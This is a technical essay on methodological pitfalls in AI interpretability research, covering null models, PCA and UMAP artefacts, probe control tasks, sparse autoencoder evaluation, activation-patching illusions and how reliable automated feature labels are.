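*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photos, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the demonstration with a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some principal components in some layers correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

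The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here means 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. It works only if the analyst counts every test, including the plots that looked dull and went in the bin. A more general method runs the whole analysis again on B null models, such as networks with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

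If none of 100 null models scores as high as the real model, p is about 0.01. If the analyst reported the best score across 12 layers, each null model's score must also be its best across the same 12 layers.

Researchers can also fix their choices in advance. Psychologists adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Researchers can still explore part of the data first. For example, a meteorologist can move the circle freely on forecasts from some years, write down the final circle, layer and test, and then run that analysis once on the other years.

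The inputs held back for the final test must not be near-copies of those used to find the pattern. The atmosphere changes little in six hours, so a random split of forecasts would put near-copies in both sets. Goodfire held out whole branches of the tree of life for this reason. Recognizing near-copies takes subject knowledge, so expertise here makes the analysis less likely to mislead. But if the method produces the same shape from almost any data, testing on held-out data won't reveal the problem.

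### Curves that PCA draws by itself

PCA can produce a smooth curve from a random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed walks with many more dimensions than steps. The steps in such a walk are almost exactly perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points is proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, and PCA gives nearly the same picture of each.

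After t of n steps, the score on component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. If θ = πt/n, the first score follows cos θ and the second follows cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1. Plotting one against the other therefore gives a parabola, a smooth arc that looks like a discovery. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

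The first six principal components capture about 91% of the variance of a high-dimensional random walk. In the line-breaking study, six components captured 95% of the variance among the averages for 150 character counts, and the averages formed a twisting curve. PCA would produce a similar result for almost any sequence that changes gradually, so the evidence that the curve matters comes mainly from the study's interventions.

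*The Purposeful Drunkard* applies the same reasoning to plots that follow an activation from layer to layer. In many networks, each layer adds its output to the previous activation, so the plot would show a smooth path even if the additions were random.

PCA can also produce waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a study by Maxwell Shinn of these "phantom oscillations", which appear when signals are smooth in time or space, or when they have the same shape but slightly different delays. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how delays do this. Suppose every neuron in a recording produces the same signal z(t), with its own strength aᵢ and a small delay or advance τᵢ. Neuron i's activity is then

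aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

PCA finds two patterns, the signal and its rate of change, though there is only one signal. If the signal is a single bump, the second pattern rises and then dips, and later components add more wiggles.

In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that gradients, waves and arches appear in PCA maps whenever genetic similarity declines with geographic distance. Some population geneticists had interpreted the gradients and waves in such maps of human genes as traces of ancient migrations. Uneven sampling can also distort a PCA plot. A plot of Europeans can resemble a map of Europe if the sample is spread evenly, but a sample of mostly Spaniards would give something closer to a distorted map of Spain. An uneven sample of bacteria could distort a plot of Evo 2's activations in the same way.

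Kitouni and colleagues considered whether phantom oscillations could explain their helix. These oscillations give each component its own frequency, with the slowest waves explaining the most variance. A helix with several turns is hard to explain this way, because it needs two components with the same frequency. The nuclear embeddings also separate even numbers from odd ones, and smoothness can't produce a pattern that reverses at every step. Any gradual change would produce the ordering along the first component. That ordering still shows that the network learned that neighbouring numbers are alike, because the embeddings started out random.

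A null model for such curves must keep the similarity between neighbours. If an analyst shuffles each coordinate separately, that similarity disappears and almost any arc will look remarkable. A random walk with the same number of points is a fairer comparison. A more specialised projection may not help. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations, has produced them from data that contained none.

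### What a UMAP plot distorts

At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance apart. A hundred such points fit in 99 dimensions, but any method that draws them on a page will make the largest distance between them at least nine times the smallest.

Biologists who study single cells rely heavily on UMAP and a similar method, t-SNE. Chari and Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. To test this, they made a plot that forced the cells into the outline of an elephant. By their measures, that plot preserved the structure of the data about as well as the standard plots did.

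*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) replied that these measures were inadequate. It instead measured whether near neighbours stayed together and whether cells of the same class did. It concluded that UMAP and t-SNE plots can provide real biological information, but agreed that they do not preserve distances. The reply convincingly defends looking for groups in a UMAP plot, but it does not justify taking measurements from one.

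*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the typical errors of these embeddings: exaggerated differences between clusters, lost differences in density, and trajectories that do not exist. The false trajectories matter most to someone looking for a feature manifold. Goodfire's UMAP plots of Evo 2 showed branching shapes, but the team measured path distances between the original activations, so those results do not depend on the plots. PCA plots also distort the data. *RNA velocity unraveled* notes that any two-dimensional plot distorts the relationships between cells, and that the distortion grows with the number of cells.

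Chari and Pachter recommend projections designed for a particular hypothesis. These avoid some of UMAP's distortions but give the analyst more freedom, so they need the held-out tests described above. Analysts who keep UMAP can use the method in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* to flag cells whose positions in the plot are unreliable.

### Probes with random labels

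A probe can succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part-of-speech tag, one of 45, from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and the control would not measure memorisation.

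| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it learned meaningless tags almost as well. Its extra accuracy is therefore not evidence that ELMo represents grammar nonlinearly.

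Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used a network with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which makes selectivity safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

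Researchers can also shuffle the labels in a way that preserves a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish a language model's intermediate states that succeeded at a task from those that failed. Success was more common at some positions in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. A microbiologist could similarly shuffle antibiotic-resistance labels only within each group of related bacteria.

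### Networks with random weights

Besides testing the probe with random labels, researchers can use random weights to test whether training the network made any difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer.

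A probe can detect sentiment even in a random network because the network still gives each word its own activation. The average over a sentence therefore records roughly which words it contains, and the probe can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies increased in later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

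An analyst can also randomise only part of a network. For a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the paper kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The probe's R² was about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. It was higher with the trained layers, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but the probe's score on the last layer also reflects much that was already in the embeddings.

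The same question arises with statistics computed directly from the input, such as word counts or, for Evo 2, the frequencies of short combinations of bases. Garg's accuracy floors address this question. An expert helps here because the most informative baseline is the best simple predictor that people in the field already know.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders leave fewer choices to the analyst, but they need null models too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored the automated labels of 100 features from each autoencoder by how well a language model could use each label to judge whether highlighted words activated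 the feature.

In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the scoring itself was not broken. The scores measure whether a feature responds consistently to something a language model can describe, and a random network has many such features, most of which respond to only one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, but the usual scores did not reflect this.

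The result may not apply to every subject. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They explain this by saying that a single rare word often carries a concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. DNA models may be more like chess, because a biologist would learn almost nothing from a feature that responds to a single base. Someone would have to run the random baseline on a model like Evo 2 to find out.

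In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. They used trained language models and fixed at random values either the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary or the patterns that determine when each feature is active.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
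| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of their baselines is less random than it seems. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model they studied, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with any given concept, while a direction trained within the 0.8 limit can reach about 0.6. The baseline's features could therefore have learned a good deal.

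Their test on artificial data is harder to dispute. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed 71% of the variance. The autoencoders found mostly the common directions, so an expert looking for something rare can't conclude from good reconstruction that the dictionary contains it.

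### Decoded but not used

A result can pass all these checks and still describe information that the network does not use, such as temperature in the earlier example, where only pressure affected the forecast. Interventions can reveal when information is unused.

Seeing no effect after deleting a component does not show that the component is unimportant, because the network may have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit alone changes nothing, so an analyst who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting one unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that the unit does matter. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, that deleting a single direction does not test whether the network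 needs the information. Its title suggests training a new probe after the deletion to see whether the information is still there.

Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an unused direction seem important. Researchers often copy one direction of an activation from run A into run B:

new h = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that returns its input x. Its middle layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The output ignores the first number, and the second is always 0, so the third does all the work.

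Suppose an input of 1 has activation (1, 0, 1), and we copy in the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5. The new activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly, even though the direction only combines a number that the output ignores with a number that never varies. The two inputs differed in the first number, and copying the direction moved part of that difference into the second number, which affects the output.

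Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who receives something. They looked for the direction that encodes which of two names comes first. One search covered a block of 3,072 units whose output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the block's dimensions have no effect on later layers. Another covered the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the table, 0% means no change in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

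| Activation copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that affects later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When the researchers removed the part of each direction that later layers ignore, the direction in the units lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. They concluded that only the residual-stream direction reflects how the model does the task.

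In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to the small network's third number, which everyone agrees is the right direction. They removed the part that the output ignores and left the remaining part at its shortened length. The right direction then failed the test, because copying from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. Scaling the remaining part back to length 1 gives 5, but so does scaling the remaining part of the misleading direction. Either way, the test does not single out the right direction in this network.

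Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since their own studies have reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely flips an answer alone. The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", because Wu and colleagues see such directions as facts about how information is spread over a network.

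The reply makes the test less convincing, but the warning still holds. The row for all 3,072 units is better evidence, because copying everything, including the supposedly important direction, did not push the model towards the wrong name. Two real signals in the block could be cancelling out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. The small network behaves the same way, since copying its first two numbers completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

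An analyst can also check whether an intervention produces activations that never occur in the network's normal use, like the 2 in the small network's second position. Stretching the nuclear helix has this problem, because it gave the later layers embeddings that had not occurred in training. The problem does not affect Richardson and colleagues' correction to the WS4 model, which did not involve running the network.

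## Automated feature extraction and how it compares with chosen analyses

Around 2015, researchers studied what a language network had learned by inspecting its neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues recount that these researchers found neurons for quotation marks, brackets and line length. Nobody can inspect a dictionary of a million features this way, so interpretability researchers now leave most of the inspection to software.

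### From activations to scored labels

The pipeline starts by running a network on a large amount of text and recording its activations at one layer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and recorded the activations at layer 19, each consisting of 4,096 numbers. If a quantity hardly varies in the chosen text, the dictionary will probably have no feature for it.

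Software then trains the sparse autoencoder. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D and the constants b and c to minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty given earlier. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their activities, while others keep only the k most active features and set the rest to zero. Each dictionary entry usually has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty on the sum by lengthening the entries and shrinking the activities, without making the activities any sparser.

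In the weather network, the falling-pressure feature is (1, −1, 0), and the encoder's weights for it could be (½, −½, 0). These weights give 1 for report A and −1 for report B, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder with 32,768 or 65,536 features each and based their main analysis on the autoencoders that reproduced more than 85% of the variance.

Even with the same text and settings, the features depend on the random numbers used to start training. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that the same autoencoder can learn very different features from the same data. One of their examples shows why good reconstruction can't establish which features are right. Suppose an activation takes only two values, u and v, each half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, one that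 always produces u and one that always produces v. Or one concept could be present three quarters of the time and produce u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a rarer concept always produces v. This also gives u and v half the time each. Under the first explanation, v identifies the concept with certainty, but under the second, the two concepts are equally likely when v appears. More data can't decide between the explanations, so someone has to assume something about the concepts, for example that each always has the same effect.

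Next, software collects inputs that activate each feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 20 per feature, five from each quarter of the feature's examples, ranked by how strongly they activated it. A language model, called the explainer, reads the examples and writes a label. If it were given only report A, it might label the pressure feature "warm coastal weather with falling pressure". Report C describes cold inland weather, so adding it would leave only the falling pressure in common.

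Finally, a language model scores the label. In the method called simulation, the model uses only the label to predict the feature's activity on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. On the four weather reports, the pressure feature's activities are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The model predicts these values exactly from the label "falling pressure", which therefore scores 1. It predicts 1, 0, 0 and 0 from the narrower label, which scores 0.58.

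Other tests use simpler judgments. In detection, the language model decides which texts activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. Purity measures whether the feature is strongly active only when the labelled concept is present. People choose the test, the explainer and the score that counts as good enough.

### Why curved quantities break up

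In the line-breaking study, ten features each covered part of one curve. Bhalla and colleagues investigated how general this is and why it happens. To get curves to look for, they first wrote sentence templates, changed one value at a time and recorded the activation at the last token.

| Quantity | What varied | Inputs | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | degrees Fahrenheit in a remark about the weather | 150 | line |
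| Age | a person's age in years | 99 | line |
| Day | the time and the day of the week | 420 | circle |
| Year | the year in a date | 199 | helix |
| Colour | the code that computers use for a colour | about 900 | bowl |

PCA produces smooth curves from almost any data that changes gradually, so the interventions are better evidence than the plots. The researchers moved an activation in steps from one average to the next, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, and the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly. They used one base sentence for each quantity.

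To produce these reference shapes, a person had to think of each quantity and write a sentence in which little else varied. The results therefore show how well sparse autoencoders represent quantities that fit into a template. They don't cover concepts without a scale, such as irony.

A dictionary can represent a circle in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues use the term capture for cases where a small group of entries spans the plane of the circle and every point on the circle uses that same group. In tiling, each entry covers a different stretch of the circle and is active only near it. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping entries are active and no small group accounts for the circle.

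The researchers prove a condition under which capture is possible. Let the coherence μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between any two entries in the dictionary. Suppose a shape lies in a flat space of k dimensions, k of the entries span that space, and the reconstruction is accurate. An ideal sparse decoder then captures the shape if

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

For a circle in a plane, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3, so any two entries must be at least about 70 degrees apart. The limit is 1/5 for a helix in three dimensions and 1/11 for a curve that needs six dimensions, like the one for character counts.

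When dictionary entries are too similar, the decoder can get a lower penalty by using entries outside the right group. Suppose a plane has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1). A point of length 1 halfway between them needs 0.71 of each, for a total activity of 1.41. If the dictionary also has the diagonal entry (0.71, 0.71), that entry alone reconstructs the point with an activity of 1. Using the diagonal entry gives a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their activities. The diagonal entry has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two, far above the limit of 1/3.

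The training objective therefore favors splitting the circle among separate dictionary entries. With twelve entries spaced evenly around it, the nearest one alone can reconstruct any point with a squared error of at most 7%. A large dictionary has room for twelve entries for one circle, and the penalty is lower when only one is used at a time.

The proof assumes a decoder that searches for the best entries for each activation, whereas a trained encoder computes all the activities in one step. The ideal decoder can also use negative amounts of an entry, which ReLU rules out. Without negative amounts, two entries cover only the part of the plane between them, so a full circle needs at least three unless a constant offset shifts it. Real dictionaries can also break the condition. The one in the DECODE study has pairs of entries with a cosine similarity above 0.40, which is too high to meet the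 condition even for a circle.

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations by adding together four shapes at a time from a set of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. They then varied how many features the autoencoder could have active at once. It captured the shapes best when that number was intermediate. The autoencoder broke the shapes up and used the same entries for unrelated ones when fewer features were active, and it diluted the shapes when more were active.

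The result in Llama was dilution, with reconstructions of a shape improving as the researchers added features well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and were active once a decade, while others tracked the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could accurately describe one of these features, but a reader could not infer the helix from it.

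This may also explain part of the instability between training runs, since a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. When the researchers compared different autoencoders, individual features matched poorly, but the features' joint description of a given shape matched well.

### Regrouping the pieces

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to put the pieces back together without labels. They recorded only whether each feature was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fitted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

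p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between features i and j after controlling for the other features. J is positive for features that capture a shape together, because they are active at the same time, and negative for features that tile a shape, because they exclude one another. The method groups features with strong links of either sign.

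Similarity between dictionary entries doesn't work as well for this purpose, because entries for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. The researchers compared five measures on colours, days and temperature. The clearest separation of these three quantities came from the Ising links and from a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is. The test used only three features per quantity, which the researchers had chosen using labels.

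On a full dictionary of 32,768 features, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, for which nobody had built a template. A person still had to recognise what this group represented. The researchers call regrouping a workaround because features that mix several quantities make the links less clear. They would prefer a method that learns whole shapes from the start.

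### Labels that miss what a feature does

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reproduces the line-breaking study on open models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for features whose average activity varied most with position in the line. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was most active about 62 characters into a line, and one in Gemma 2 9B at about 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line.

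The automatic labels often sounded plausible but missed these features' role in tracking position, though T-Tech doesn't report how many labels failed this way. The labels probably missed this role because the explainer works from the words in the examples, and a word looks the same wherever it falls in a line. The team saw the pattern only when they sorted the activity by position, which they did because they already suspected position mattered.

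The team's own analysis was also limited because, with every line wrapped at 150 characters, it could not distinguish a feature for the characters used so far from one for the characters left. Gurnee and colleagues could distinguish them because they used 28 line widths.

If a bad label reliably got a low score, researchers could filter such labels out. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable the scores are. They took about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. To measure reliability, they used

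variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes. Near 0, the differences between features are mostly noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
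| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference except in fuzzing, but drawing new examples from the same texts nearly eliminated the differences between features. With simulation, detection and purity scoring, the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. This instability wasn't visible in average scores. In Pythia-160M, for example, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text.

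Some mismatch between different text collections is to be expected, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the top features also failed to match between two collections of general web text, where differences in subject matter are a weak explanation.

Van der Ben and colleagues also used the scores to compare three kinds of sparse autoencoder, as many papers do. In simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the kind of autoencoder for less than 7%. The exact shares may differ in other settings, because the study used a single model as the scorer and one layer of each network. But the ranking problem is serious for anyone who wants to show a subject expert the "best" features, since another draw could produce a different list. Averaging the scores over many draws would help.

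### Three specialists and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for checking feature labels, and asked three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience to use it on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. The researchers sorted features into five categories: features that were well explained, features whose label missed a spelling pattern, features whose label missed a context, noisy features with no common pattern in their examples, and pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily. Each researcher made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours, and software extended these to the remaining features.

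By this count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. Most of the failures therefore came from the dictionary, so a better explainer would not fix them.

Some failures were visible only when two features were compared, so a scorer that examines one feature at a time can't detect them. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each had a reasonable label, but together they divided the words in a way that makes no conceptual sense.

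To compare human judgment with automatic scores, one of the researchers relabelled 233 features with help from a language model. The measure of agreement, macro-F1, weights the five categories equally and equals 1 when every assignment matches.

| Source of the categories | Agreement with the new labels |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One specialist, extended by software | 0.37 to 0.41 |
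| Two specialists, extended by software | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three specialists | 0.62 |

The last row makes the method look better than it is, because at least one of the three specialists had judged each of the 233 features by hand. A specialist's own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but those that software extended from them scored only 0.23 to 0.29, and software assigned the categories for nearly all of the 16,384 features. The new labels also reflect one researcher's understanding of the categories.

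The specialists' clearest advantage was in recognising noise. Their sessions identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while the automatic rule identified 10% and rated 58% as well explained. However, one specialist, who read the automatic descriptions before the examples, was influenced by them and later reversed three judgments. The other two formed their own hypotheses first and did not have this problem.

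### Probing for named concepts

People who already know which concept they want can train a probe for it, so the probe is the baseline for judging a feature dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a text came from ChatGPT.

For each dataset, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded the activation at the last token. The ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used this activation directly. The sparse-autoencoder probe used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

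The researchers imagined someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They compared this person's results with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test result would have been unfair to the ordinary methods. With plenty of balanced data, the person would pick a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would be slightly worse than without those probes.

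Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabeled up to half of the examples. Features gave no average advantage in any of these conditions. They tested them because features could be more useful when data are poor, since a dictionary of sensible concepts leaves less room to fit chance patterns.

They did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" does not indicate this limitation.

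Earlier work had reported a small advantage for features, and the researchers could partly reproduce it. Their sparse-autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets when they used each feature's activity at the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest activity anywhere in the text. The share fell to 8.7% once they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

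In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) used directions from linear classifiers to detect objects in a standard set of photos. The F1 score was 0.36 when they used the last token's score, 0.67 when they averaged the scores of an image's tokens, and 0.83 when they looked only for extremely high scores. A comparison between features and probes therefore means little unless token scores are combined in the same way for both.

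### Steering, and a reply

The other main comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tested whether researchers can both detect a concept and use it. It drew concepts from the automatic labels of existing sparse autoencoders, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote 72 texts containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The detection test also included misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

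For steering, the researchers changed the activations while the model answered an instruction, with the aim of bringing the concept into the answer. A language model rated the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 2, and the researchers took the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A response that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge instead of answering a question about cooking therefore scores 0.

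Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by training the model further. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test.

This design tests the labels as well as the features. If a feature has the wrong label, AxBench tests it on a concept that it doesn't represent, whereas the supervised methods learn each concept from new examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but a user searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it because its automatic label referred to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

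Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied by replacing the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as biology, law and cooking, where users tag their own posts. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which a feature was active, predicted the tag whenever this share passed a threshold, and scored each pairing of feature and tag:

2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN)

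TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which tends to be higher for common tags. They instead set w so that each tag was scored as if it appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm therefore counts about ten times.

They dropped rare tags, kept only features that seemed able to affect the output, and took the 50 best pairs. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of further training that adds only a small number of weights, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

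The reply shows that poor labels and poor selection explain a good deal of the AxBench result. It doesn't show how much, because the steering strength was also chosen separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one setting for all. Taking the 50 best pairs also makes the test easier than AxBench. The result shows that some features steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind needs a good feature for that concept.

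The improved method is also no longer unsupervised, because it uses tags from people who knew enough about baseball or biology to classify a post. The dictionary, learned without labels, performed well only after the researchers added this knowledge.

### Concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are suited to searching for unknown concepts. Neither of the two comparisons above tests this, because a benchmark can only test for concepts that people already know. The evidence for the argument comes from individual cases, such as the line-breaking study, where features led the researchers to correct their choice of probe, and the group of features for measurement error.

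Kantamneni and colleagues found two more cases while looking for something else. One of their datasets contains sentences that linguists use to test grammatical judgment. A single feature seemed to detect ungrammatical text, but it was also active on many sentences labeled grammatical, most of which turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, the result differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them.

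The other case was the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A punctuation feature separated them fairly well, so the researchers looked at how the texts ended. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting anything about the writing itself.

In both cases, the researchers later got the same insight from logistic regression, which weakens the claim that only features could have found these problems. Still, they found the problems through features first, and the features were easier to inspect. A probe gives one direction that mixes everything separating the classes, and someone has to think of running it on other text to see what it picks up. The features were already separate and came with examples to read. This convenience could determine whether a subject expert with limited time notices the confound.

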